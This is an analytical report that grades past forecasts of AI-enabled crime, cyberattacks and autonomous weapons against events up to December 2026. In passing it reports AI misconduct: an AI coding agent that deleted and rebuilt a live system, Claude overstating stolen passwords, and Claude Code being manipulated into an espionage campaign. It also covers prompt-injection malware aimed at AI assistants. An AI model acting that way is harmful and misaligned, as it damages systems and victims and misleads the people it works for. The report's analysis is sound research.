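Criminals began to use AI openly only after capable language models became cheap and publicly available. In 2023 sellers on criminal forums advertised chatbots such as WormGPT, which would write phishing emails that mainstream products would not. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed that hackers linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had used language models, mostly for routine work such as research, translation and fixing code. By then Cylance's prediction had come true, more than five years after its deadline.

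These early users treated AI as an assistant. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes attackers who had handed most of the work to it. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had manipulated Anthropic's Claude Code tool into attacking about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), AI did 80–90% of the work, from finding weak points to preparing stolen data for removal. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

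This was close to the "machine" side of the "machine vs. machine" battle that Carbon Black's respondents had thought premature, though people still chose the targets and approved the important steps. A catalogue of malware research lists 37 labelled groups under the misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026, and one under the espionage report. One company was therefore finding misuse by many groups, but the two numbers don't measure the growth of hacking because the later report covers misuse in general.

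AI also changed the search for software flaws. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and found that the share of flaws attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

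If attackers exploit a steady 1.4% of flaws, the number they exploit rises with the total. At that rate, they would exploit about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 for the smaller 2025 total, so the number would have doubled. The steady share is still partly reassuring, because attackers might have exploited a larger fraction if AI had made every published flaw easy to use.

The most alarming flaws of the year were in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). Word had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access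 to their sites because they feared that hackers would use AI to attack before the fixes were in place. As of 26 October, the documented disruption had come from such precautions. Attackers had broken into a researcher's vulnerable decoy servers by then, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

### Power, water, transport and cloud services

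Attacks on physical infrastructure progressed similarly, from attempts to intrusions to small disruptions. In the spring of 2026, the industrial security firm Dragos reported that hackers had used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to try to reach the industrial systems of the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico.

That July, hackers attacked the control systems of 30 community water systems in Minnesota, with signs of Iranian involvement, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*. In August the National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers, small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps, and called this "not a theoretical risk". Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that this type of device had played a key role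 in the attacks on American water systems. In some towns hackers altered the water pressure, and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution.

This is the best-supported case of AI helping to disrupt a public utility, but the agencies only linked the scripts to a type of controller. They did not show that a script changed the pressure in a particular town. The experts Sabin interviewed said that AI hadn't fundamentally changed how hackers break in, but that it had reduced the time and expertise they needed to understand specialised equipment. Hackers might once have had to buy the device or study its manuals.

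Around the same time, Iran-backed hackers reportedly forced a British power plant to shut down for four days, though the wider electricity supply was unaffected. One security specialist told Sabin, with medium confidence, that the same group carried out the British and American attacks. It is unclear whether AI played any part in the British attack.

AI's role is much clearer in a set of attacks that the Swiss government confirmed in November 2026. According to *ИИ добрался до критической инфраструктуры* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian site SecurityLab, the authorities recorded five attacks within a few days by AI agents, programs that can look for weaknesses, choose tools and change tactics without constant human direction. Four succeeded. Three of the five targets were operators of critical infrastructure, and the attackers got into the systems of two of them. The attacks caused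 no serious disruption, and there was no sign that the attackers had reached industrial controls. The two intrusions therefore count as breaches of critical infrastructure under the looser meaning of "breach" in the Black Hat survey, but not under the stricter one.

In the same month, Microsoft's services failed for a day, the Federal Aviation Administration halted flights across the United States for hours, and several banks had trouble processing transactions. Skinner (2026), in *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*, reports that officials found no evidence of malice or of a connection between the failures. Officials traced the aviation failure to an upgrade of ageing equipment. There is no evidence for counting these outages as infrastructure failures caused by AI.

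AI systems have also caused outages by their own actions, although on a small scale. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon engineers had let an AI coding agent change a live system in December 2025. The agent deleted and rebuilt the system, which interrupted a cloud service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed the permissions its staff had set and said the interruption affected one service in part of China. That same month, a power cut unrelated to AI knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road and worsened the traffic jams.

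In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which relays traffic for a large share of the web, made many popular sites unreachable for about three hours. The company's software crashed while loading an oversized file for a machine-learning system that detects bots. An ordinary database change had produced the file, and the model hadn't made a mistake, so this was a conventional software failure rather than an AI failure.

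As of December 2026, there seems to be no documented case of AI causing or enabling a regional blackout, a citywide loss of water or a national transport stoppage. Such an event would be hard to miss, although investigators might not discover AI's part in it. If the Black Hat respondents had specified an AI-enabled attack that disrupted American infrastructure, their prediction would have failed in 2019 and come true in limited form in the summer of 2026.

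### Verdicts

| Prediction | Deadline | Deadline verdict | Present verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance: criminals will likely use AI in attacks | August 2018 | Did not happen | Happened |
| Carbon Black: security stays "human vs. human" for at least five years | Early 2022 | Happened | Happened |
| Webroot: companies cannot protect digital assets without AI | November 2020 | Cannot be resolved | Cannot be resolved |
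| Black Hat: successful attack on US critical infrastructure, meaning intrusion (no AI specified) | June 2019 | Happened | Happened |
| Black Hat: the same, meaning disruption (no AI specified) | June 2019 | Happened in limited form | Happened |
| Gartner: 30% of "AI cyberattacks" use poisoning, model theft or adversarial samples | December 2022 | Cannot be resolved | Cannot be resolved |

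## The 2018 Malicious Use report, scenario by scenario

The security professionals in these surveys answered one question about AI attacks. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes possible attacks in detail, so its accuracy is much easier to judge.

The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) chaired it, and they invited specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures looked useful, but the report mentions no vote on which attacks looked likely. Brundage, Avin and 24 co-authors published the report a year later.

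*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) considered only technology that existed, at least as a research demonstration, or was plausible within five years. Strictly speaking, that limit applies to the technology, not the attacks. The University of Cambridge press release gave the period as "five to ten years", but CSER's *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?* (2019) gave it as five. The deadline used here is February 2023, five years after the 2018 report was published.

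"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" describes its scenarios as "not intended to be definitive forecasts". It says that some might prove technically impossible in five years, others might be possible but never happen, and a few were already happening on a small scale. A scenario that did not happen therefore doesn't prove the report wrong.

### The general predictions

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" is more committed to its general argument than to its individual scenarios. It argues that AI is efficient, because a trained system can do a task more cheaply or quickly than a person, and scalable, because extra computing power lets the system do the task many more times. AI also spreads fast, since other researchers can often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks. Attackers usually have to choose between a few careful attacks and many crude ones, and AI makes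 that choice less necessary by automating skilled work at low cost.

Suppose a fraudster spends $20 of labour researching and writing each email, and 5% of recipients fall for it. The fraud pays only if the average victim loses more than $400 ($20 ÷ 0.05). If software writes equally good emails for 10 cents each, the threshold falls to $2, and almost anyone is worth targeting.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* concluded that, without adequate defences, AI would expand existing threats and introduce new ones. It predicted that attacks would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to attribute and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI systems. The condition about defences could excuse any failed prediction, so the predictions are judged here without it.

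Existing threats expanded, but after the deadline. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who seemed unable to write encryption code unaided, but who had built ransomware with Claude and was selling it for $400 to $1,200. The Malicious Use report predicted this kind of new attacker. New threats arrived sooner, with criminals using cloned voices for fraud in 2019.

The evidence on whether AI makes attacks more effective is mixed. Experiments described below show that AI makes phishing emails more persuasive. In hacking, AI so far seems to have increased the number of attacks more than their success rate, since few of the attempted intrusions in the espionage campaign that used Claude Code succeeded.

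The Malicious Use report suggested testing its prediction about targeting by checking whether spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one person) grew as a share of all phishing. No public count seems to separate spear phishing from other phishing reliably over the whole period, so this prediction cannot be resolved.

The prediction about attribution can't be resolved either. The known cases count against it, but they are probably the easy ones to attribute. Criminals who use a commercial model leave their requests on the company's servers, which helped Anthropic identify the group behind the espionage campaign. Attackers who run a model on their own computers leave no such record.

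Attacks on AI systems did become common, but mostly by a method the report did not describe. It covered altered images and corrupted training data, whereas attackers now often use prompt injection, which means putting instructions in text that an AI system will read. In August 2025, hackers who had tampered with the programming tool Nx used malware that directly instructed the AI assistants on victims' computers to look for passwords and keys. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that AI agents handling email could fail to stop phishing more than 97% of the time. That benchmark result came from agents given the worst instructions the researchers could find, and it does not measure how often criminals exploit this weakness.

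### The listed scenarios

The Malicious Use report lists 19 kinds of attack. For physical attacks, this table counts only those by non-state groups. Including attacks by armies would raise the verdict on swarms in particular.

| Scenario | February 2023 | December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Digital** | | | |
| Tailored messages that imitate real contacts | Did not happen | Happened | Criminals and state hackers write phishing emails with language models |
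| AI finds software flaws for attackers | Did not happen | Happened | Espionage campaign using Claude Code, 2025 |
| More autonomous hacking | Did not happen | Happened | The same campaign; attacks on Swiss organisations, 2026 |
| Human-like bots overwhelm a service | Cannot be resolved | Cannot be resolved | Traffic rarely shows whether AI produced it |
| AI does routine criminal work | Happened in limited form | Happened | Software that solves CAPTCHAs, 2020; chatbots that negotiate ransoms, 2025 |
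| AI picks the most profitable victims | Cannot be resolved | Happened in limited form | A criminal used Claude to set ransoms from victims' finances, 2025 |
| Attacks on AI inside products | Happened in limited form | Happened | Spammers tried to mistrain Gmail's filter, 2017–2018; prompt injection later |
| Copying a model through its answers | Did not happen | Happened | Anthropic's account of mass copying through fake accounts, 2026 |
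| **Physical** | | | |
| Terrorists repurpose commercial systems | Happened in limited form | Happened in limited form | Many drone bombs with little AI; no driverless cars |
| Unskilled people gain expert abilities | Did not happen | Happened in limited form | Bombing suspects asked chatbots about explosives, 2025 |
| One person attacks with many autonomous drones | Did not happen | Did not happen | No documented case found |
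| Swarms of cooperating robots | Did not happen | Did not happen | No documented case found |
| Attackers further away in time and space | Happened in limited form | Happened in limited form | Houthi drones fly preset routes for over 1,000 km |
| **Political** | | | |
| Automated surveillance suppresses dissent | Happened | Happened | Xinjiang and Moscow |
| Realistic fake videos of leaders | Happened in limited form | Happened | A crude fake of Ukraine's president, 2022; better ones later |
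| Personalised disinformation in swing districts | Cannot be resolved | Cannot be resolved | Only the recipients see the messages |
| Automated influence campaigns | Did not happen | Happened in limited form | Claude helped to run over 100 fake accounts, 2025 |
| Floods of false or distracting content | Did not happen | Happened in limited form | Pro-Russian sites published millions of automated articles, 2024 |
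| Feeds steer users towards or away from content | Happened | Happened | Yandex's news page hid much of the war in Ukraine from Russians, 2022 |

At the five-year deadline, 2 of the 19 scenarios had happened in full and 5 in limited form. By December 2026, 9 had happened in full and 6 in limited form. The Malicious Use report gave the digital and physical scenarios the same five years, but six of the eight digital scenarios have now happened in full and none of the five physical ones have.

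The Malicious Use report predicted that digital attackers would rely on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, for instance by altering malware until antivirus software no longer detected it. Most of the digital attacks it described instead depended on capable language models and came only once those were available.

### Spear phishing

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* includes a story about Jackie, who manages a company's security robot and likes model trains. An AI system infers her hobby from her online profile and shows her an advertisement for a train sale. When she opens an infected brochure, criminals steal her password to the robot. Even in this story, AI does only part of the work, because a human freelancer writes the malicious code.

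Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) published the best-known measurement of this kind of attack in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Their software searched the web for information about each target, wrote a profile and composed an email. The table shows how many people clicked the link.

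| Email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. A year earlier, AI had needed human help to match experts. Heiding and colleagues also estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable for attackers with many targets.

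The AI emails clearly outperformed the ordinary email, but their tie with the human experts' email is less certain. With about 25 people in a group, a click rate of 54% has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, offering a research collaboration, while the AI tailored each message to its reader. This is still a fair comparison of the effort involved, since few criminals would research 25 people by hand.

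The participants had also told the researchers their field and where they worked or studied. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* notes that about 9% to 20% of people fall for phishing in ordinary simulations. When Reuters and Heiding sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in 2025, about 11% clicked. So 54% is a plausible figure for well-researched emails to students, but not for AI phishing in general.

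*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) gives some support to the 2018 report's claim that tailoring matters. Participants rated AI-written emails based on public social media posts as slightly more realistic than phishing emails from an industry archive (4.17 against 3.77). Emails that seemed more personal aroused less suspicion. Seven of the ten most suspicious emails were weakly personalised, compared with two of the ten least suspicious.

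The effect on actual crime is much harder to measure. Heiding and colleagues cite a rise in phishing complaints to the FBI from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023. But the FBI had already received about 324,000 in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and the number fell to about 193,000 in 2024. These figures don't show a rise in convincing phishing emails, though they could miss one because they include only people who noticed the phishing and reported it.

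*Phishing Rises Three Times Faster in Europe Than Globally* (Poireault, 2026) reported that phishing detections by the security company Proofpoint had risen within a year to 4.5 times their previous level in Europe and 1.5 times worldwide. AI could help explain the difference because, as the 2018 report foresaw, criminals no longer need to know Dutch or Czech to write to people in those languages. However, the counts don't show who or what wrote the emails.

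The scenario rates "did not happen" if judged in February 2023, when ChatGPT was less than three months old, but "happened" if judged now. Defences also remain partly effective. In the experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of 363 phishing emails and flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, a filter that wrongly flags 15% of them would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Ask a security trainer* advises journalists that AI phishing is more effective and widespread, but that largely the same precautions still work.

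### The ransomware epidemic

The second scenario in the Malicious Use report is about fictional ransomware called WannaLaugh. Researchers first use neural networks to find software flaws, which makes large companies safer. After a year or two, criminal gangs in eastern Europe adopt the method and release malware that spreads between household devices over Wi-Fi. It infects hundreds of millions of devices, and tens of millions of people pay €300 each.

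The name and much of the plot echo WannaCry, a worm that infected more than 200,000 computers in May 2017 without AI. The outbreak in the story is about a thousand times larger. Even ten million payments of €300 would total €3 billion. By comparison, the analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that all ransomware payments in 2023, then a record year, came to about $1.25 billion.

The first half of the scenario has come true. Researchers have used AI to find flaws such as those in PHP, and companies with good security teams could fix them quickly. There is no sign yet of the second half, in which criminals use the same methods against neglected phones and gadgets, but in the scenario that happens a year or two after the first half.

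AI-enabled extortion has happened, but on a far smaller scale than the scenario describes. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threatened to publish it unless they paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. The security firm Check Point thought a gang called FunkSec had probably used AI to help write its ransomware. FunkSec claimed over 85 victims in December 2024, though some of the data it leaked was recycled from older thefts. The scenario therefore rates as "did not happen" in 2023 and "happened in limited form" now.

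Better AI might not close that gap, because the scenario was wrong about what criminals wanted. Ransomware gangs moved from households to organisations that could pay millions. Colonial Pipeline paid about $4.4 million in 2021. To collect that much at $300 each, the criminals would have needed payments from nearly 15,000 people instead of negotiating with one company.

### The robot and the minister

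In the third story, someone buys a cleaning robot for cash in Potsdam, hides a bomb in it and sends it into the car park of a German ministry. The robot follows the ministry's own robots, which are the same model, into a lift and spends the morning sweeping corridors. When it recognises the finance minister's face, it drives up to her and explodes. The police trace the robot to the shop but cannot identify the buyer.

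Nothing like this appears to have happened by either date, though two events resemble parts of it. In August 2018, attackers flew two commercial drones carrying explosives towards Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro at a parade in Caracas, injuring several soldiers but not him. In 2024, hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American homes, shouted racist abuse through the robots' speakers and used one to chase a dog.

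The technology probably wasn't the main obstacle. Face recognition and indoor navigation were available in 2018, and the Malicious Use report was right that people would get used to robots in their buildings. But an assassin needs only one method that works, and simpler ones exist. The man who killed Japan's former prime minister Shinzo Abe in July 2022 used a homemade gun. A robot would have protected his anonymity only if he could also obtain a suitable bomb, get the robot past security and test the setup unnoticed.

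### Drones and the gap in physical defence

The Malicious Use report also predicted that, for physical attacks in general, there would be "a growing gap between attack capabilities and defense capabilities" in the near term. Drones and software were cheap and available everywhere, while radar, jammers and nets were expensive and would protect only airports, bases and other obvious targets.

Non-state groups have used drones much more since the report came out, though Islamic State was already dropping grenades from them in Iraq before then. Criminal gangs in Mexico adopted the tactic, and the country's defence ministry counted 5 attacks with bomb-carrying drones in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in roughly the first eight months of 2023. In October 2023, drones killed at least 89 people at a graduation ceremony at a Syrian military academy. Three months later, a militia's drone got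 past the defences of a US base in Jordan and killed three American soldiers.

Almost none of this needed AI beyond the automatic stabilisation that any consumer drone has. A person usually steers the drone by watching its camera feed, or programs a route using satellite navigation. When armies began to jam the radio link, one response was software that could finish the attack alone. Another was a thin fibre-optic cable trailed behind the drone, which keeps a human in control. There seems to be no well-documented case of a non-state group using a drone that chose its victim by itself.

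The prediction of a growing gap is rated "happened in limited form" at both dates. It was right about places at war or with powerful criminal gangs. The Malicious Use report also warned about undefended crowds in rich countries, but they have mostly been spared, perhaps because police intercept plots, explosives are hard to get, or few people have tried. The report's observation that human-piloted drones were already a serious threat has held up better than what it said about autonomy.

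### Surveillance of dissent

The fourth story was the closest to existing practice. Avinash, who is angry about corruption, writes rants online and buys smoke bombs for a protest. A police officer arrests him at work because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him, and tells him he can't argue with 99.9% accuracy.

A system that is 99.9% accurate can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. If it watches ten million adults, of whom 100 are planning violence, and is right about 99.9% of people in each group, it will flag nearly all of the 100 but also about 10,000 harmless people. Only about 1% of those it flags will be dangerous. A government that wants to intimidate its critics may accept those errors.

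China was running something similar before the report appeared. The repression was on a larger scale than in the story but needed less AI. According to official documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, a police data system in Xinjiang flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to what they called "education and training". Human Rights Watch examined the system's phone app and found that many of its checks were simple rules, such as alerting police if someone other than the owner was driving a car.

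The role of face recognition was clearer in Moscow. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights concluded that the police had used face recognition to identify him from pictures online, and probably also to find him in the metro. It found that this violated his rights. Also in 2023, Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that face-recognition cameras had helped the police arrest hundreds of protesters.

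It is less certain how far this has spread. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found in 2019 that at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance, but his count included many democracies and any use of the technology, such as ordinary policing. Language models now also do some of the reading. In February 2025 OpenAI banned users who had used ChatGPT to work on a tool that they said would report calls for protest to the Chinese authorities. The scenario had happened by both dates. It was the easiest on the list to get right, because the Malicious Use report predicted that governments would continue something they had already begun.

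### Two forecasts from 2020

Two groups repeated the exercise in 2020. In August, University College London announced a ranking of 20 crimes that AI might enable over the next 15 years, in *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat*. In November, the security company Trend Micro, the United Nations crime institute UNICRI and the European Union's police agency Europol published *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, which has a long list of future scenarios but no ranking.

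The university's ranking came from a two-day workshop in February 2019 with 31 people from academia, government, the police and business. Small groups sorted the crimes by harm, criminal profit, how achievable they were and how hard they would be to defeat. The organisers added achievability to difficulty of defeat, added harm to profit, and used the smaller of the two sums, so a crime had to be both feasible and damaging to rank high.

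The table applies this report's present verdicts to the 20 crimes.

| Concern in the ranking | Happened | Limited form | Did not happen | Cannot be resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (6 crimes) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Medium (8 crimes) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Low (6 crimes) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The low-ranked crimes came true at least as often as the high-ranked ones. The top-ranked crime, impersonation by fake audio and video, was a good prediction. The workshop imagined criminals posing as someone's child to get money from elderly parents, and *AI crime* (Maras, 2026) describes a similar fraud, in which grandparents get a distressing call that seems to come from a grandchild. Tailored phishing and AI-written fake news were also in the top group, but so were terrorist attacks with driverless vehicles, which participants rated highly achievable and which do not seem to have happened.

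The participants ranked forgery, meaning fake art or music sold under someone else's name, at the bottom and thought it the least likely to succeed. In 2023 a forger sold collectors several AI-generated songs as unreleased recordings by the singer Frank Ocean, for thousands of dollars. AI-written fake reviews and AI-assisted stalking also ranked low, and both happened.

This criticism is partly unfair because the ranking measured how worried people should be, not how likely each crime was. A forged song matters less than a lorry driven into a crowd, even if the song is far more probable. The 15-year period also runs until 2034, so the misses aren't final. Still, achievability made up half of the likelihood score, and the experts put driverless attacks and forgery in the wrong order on it.

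Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol started from what criminals were already doing. They searched a large malware collection for traces of popular machine-learning software, and Trend Micro's own records for malware that contacted online AI services, but found neither. On criminal forums they found more modest uses: a CAPTCHA-solving neural network that rented for 4,000 roubles a week, and bots that imitated human listeners to earn money from Spotify. In July 2025 Ukrainian officials reported malware of the kind the second search had looked for, which used an online language model to generate the commands it ran on a victim's computer.

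Their best scenarios concerned GPT-3, a text generator OpenAI released in June 2020. They expected criminals to use such systems to write phishing emails in less common languages, to imitate a chief executive's style and to produce working code without knowing how to program. All of this has happened. They also imagined criminals using many ride-hailing cars to block a city's streets, and in 2025 a prankster in San Francisco got 50 people to summon driverless taxis to the same dead-end street.

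Other scenarios on the list were poor predictions. The Malicious Use report called it safe to assume that criminals would "soon" have tiny drones that recognise a face and carry a gram of explosive, but there is no sign that they do. AI-supported ransomware has not spread by itself through international companies either.

Ranking therefore didn't predict which crimes would happen any better than listing did. The more useful difference was the evidence each group used. The November report could draw on GPT-3, a working system, while the workshop had met more than a year earlier, when text generators were much weaker. Still, readers can check a ranking's order, whereas a long list gets credit for its hits and loses little for its misses.

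The workshop's ranking of 20 crimes also left out the production of sexual images of children. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* lists child sexual abuse material among the areas where AI-enabled crime is particularly evident, along with financial crime, phishing and romance scams. The ranking covered those other three at least in part.

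## Open letters and films about autonomous weapons

The attackers in the Malicious Use report's physical scenarios were mostly terrorists and assassins, but campaigners against autonomous weapons worried at least as much about armies. They wanted governments to ban weapons that select and attack targets without a human choosing each one, and argued for this in open letters in 2015 and 2017 and in a short film. Although the letters and film were appeals rather than forecasts, they contain several claims about the future that a grader can check.

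### The 2015 letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) came out on 28 July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. An early count by Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition of campaign groups, gives 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 other signatories. The signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. These numbers measure support for a ban, not confidence in the letter's predictions.

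There are four predictions, each with a criterion that would settle it:

- Feasibility: armies would be able to deploy autonomous weapons "within years, not decades". This is true if a weapon can search an area and attack targets of a given kind without a person choosing each one.
- Arms race: if any major military power "pushes ahead", a global arms race is "virtually inevitable". This is true if rival powers expand their programmes in response to one another.
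- Mass production: autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for every significant military power to mass-produce. This is true if several armies have thousands of them at roughly the price of ordinary drones.
- Spread: it would be only a matter of time before they reached terrorists, dictators who wanted to control their own people, and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. One documented attack by any of these would be enough.

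Only the first prediction has a date, and it is vague. This report's ten-year rule sets a deadline of July 2025 for all four, which is a little strict for the last two.

The feasibility prediction was already true in 2015 if any target counts. Israel's Harpy, a drone dating from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at enemy radars it detects. The letter gives a more demanding example, an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet set criteria and kills them. That is the fairer test, because people signed the letter out of fear for human lives.

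### The founders' letter and *Slaughterbots*

The second letter, in August 2017, came from the founders of robotics and AI companies. ITPro's *Elon Musk and 115 robotics experts write to the UN* counted 116 signatories from 26 countries and described it as odd that they did not explicitly ask for a ban. The signatories warned that autonomous weapons would allow wars on a larger scale than ever, fought faster than people can comprehend. They also warned that despots and terrorists could use such weapons against innocent populations, and that hackers could make the weapons misbehave.

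The claim about scale and speed is correct only if autonomous weapons have made a war larger than earlier wars and too fast for commanders to follow. One attack on civilians is enough to confirm the second claim, and one hijacked weapon the third. The founders wrote that these things "can" happen, so they deserve little credit if they do happen.

*Slaughterbots*, a film of about eight minutes, came out in November 2017. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, made it with the Future of Life Institute. In the film, a salesman shows an audience a drone that fits in his palm, recognises faces and carries a few grams of explosive. He boasts that a $25 million order is enough to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill senators and student activists. At the end, Russell tells viewers that the film shows what would result from combining and shrinking existing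 technologies.

The criterion is an attack in which many small drones pick out individual people and kill dozens of them. It again concerns the kind of harm, not the plot. Neither the second letter nor the film includes a date for what it predicts, so the ten-year rule sets their deadlines at August and November 2027, respectively.

### From launch to strike

A drone attack has four steps:

1. Someone chooses an area and sends the drone there.
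2. A person or a program recognises an object in the camera image, such as a tank or a soldier.
3. A person or a program selects which object to attack.
4. The drone steers into the target and explodes.

Software has handled the fourth step in homing missiles for decades, and few people object. Software that also does the second step is only giving advice as long as a person still makes the selection. The definition in the 2015 letter depends on the third step, selection. A person takes the first step in every reported case, so a sceptic can always say that no weapon is fully autonomous.

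The signatories made this confusion worse by writing that autonomous weapons act "without human intervention". *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* (Ganascia, Tessier and Powers, 2018) points out that this phrase shortens an American military definition, which covers a weapon that, "once activated", can select and attack targets without *further* intervention. The full definition is better because someone always has to launch the weapon.

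How much the software decides at the third step also depends on how much the person decided at the first. The software has almost nothing to choose if a commander sends a drone to a field containing only a tank, but if the commander sends the same drone to a town with instructions to attack vehicles, the software chooses which vehicles to attack and therefore who is killed.

### Libya, 2020

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on fighting in Libya the previous year, when Turkish-backed government forces were pursuing troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating convoys, and that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge.

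The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, and it did not make clear whether piloted drones or autonomous weapons hit the convoys. Its physical evidence was photographs of a wrecked Kargu-2, which show that the weapon was in Libya but not whether an operator was controlling it. Many news stories still described the attack as the first time a robot had killed someone autonomously.

STM, the manufacturer, had advertised the drone's autonomous abilities, but its head later said that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. People chose where to send the drones, but it is unclear whether they also chose the targets. It is therefore impossible to determine whether an autonomous killing took place in Libya.

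### A test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 *New Scientist* reported that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a Ukrainian test about two years earlier. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company. The Ukrainian news site Glavnoe reported him as saying that a Ukrainian unit sent ten quadcopters to a section of the front three to five kilometres away, where they switched to searching for targets (Shpodareva, 2026). The drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video. The unit later sent piloted drones to look at the results.

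Accounts differ on what they found. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports two dead soldiers, while Shpodareva quotes Kokhanovskyy, who wasn't at the test, as saying "several soldiers and one truck". PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*, a Hungarian report, adds that his present company took no part, that no footage is public and that nobody can independently confirm the story. Even the bodies are weak evidence that the drones killed anyone, because many other weapons were killing people on that front.

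The date is uncertain too. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) puts the test in mid-2024, and the technology site Tom's Hardware also gives 2024. But Kokhanovskyy said it happened during counteroffensive operations near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Ukraine's counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, when the Institute for the Study of War (2023), an American research group, described it as tying down elite Russian units, but by mid-2024 the Russians were attacking at Chasiv Yar. Either the test happened in 2023 or Kokhanovskyy meant a local counterattack. Both dates fall before July 2025, so the verdict on the 2015 letter is the same.

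If the story is true, people decided to launch the drones, chose the zone and accepted that software would direct the drones to attack whatever they found there. Kokhanovskyy called the operation a test and said the unit never used the method more widely.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. They concluded that an operator had programmed the drone, a fixed-wing Molniya, to fly to a particular petrol station. Near the end of the flight, software chose the exact target, probably propane tanks.

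Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way to its targets, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. In this report's terms, the deaths were AI-enabled, because Russia used the drone as a weapon, and probably also AI-caused, because the drone hit something it was not aiming at.

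The investigators' evidence came from the wreckage of this drone and of others like it:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator, and the group of about six emitted no radio signals.
- Each recovered drone that reporters saw contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots that costs a few hundred dollars.
- The computer was unencrypted and held images of the terrain.
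- Its code listed the kinds of object that the drone was to recognise and attack.

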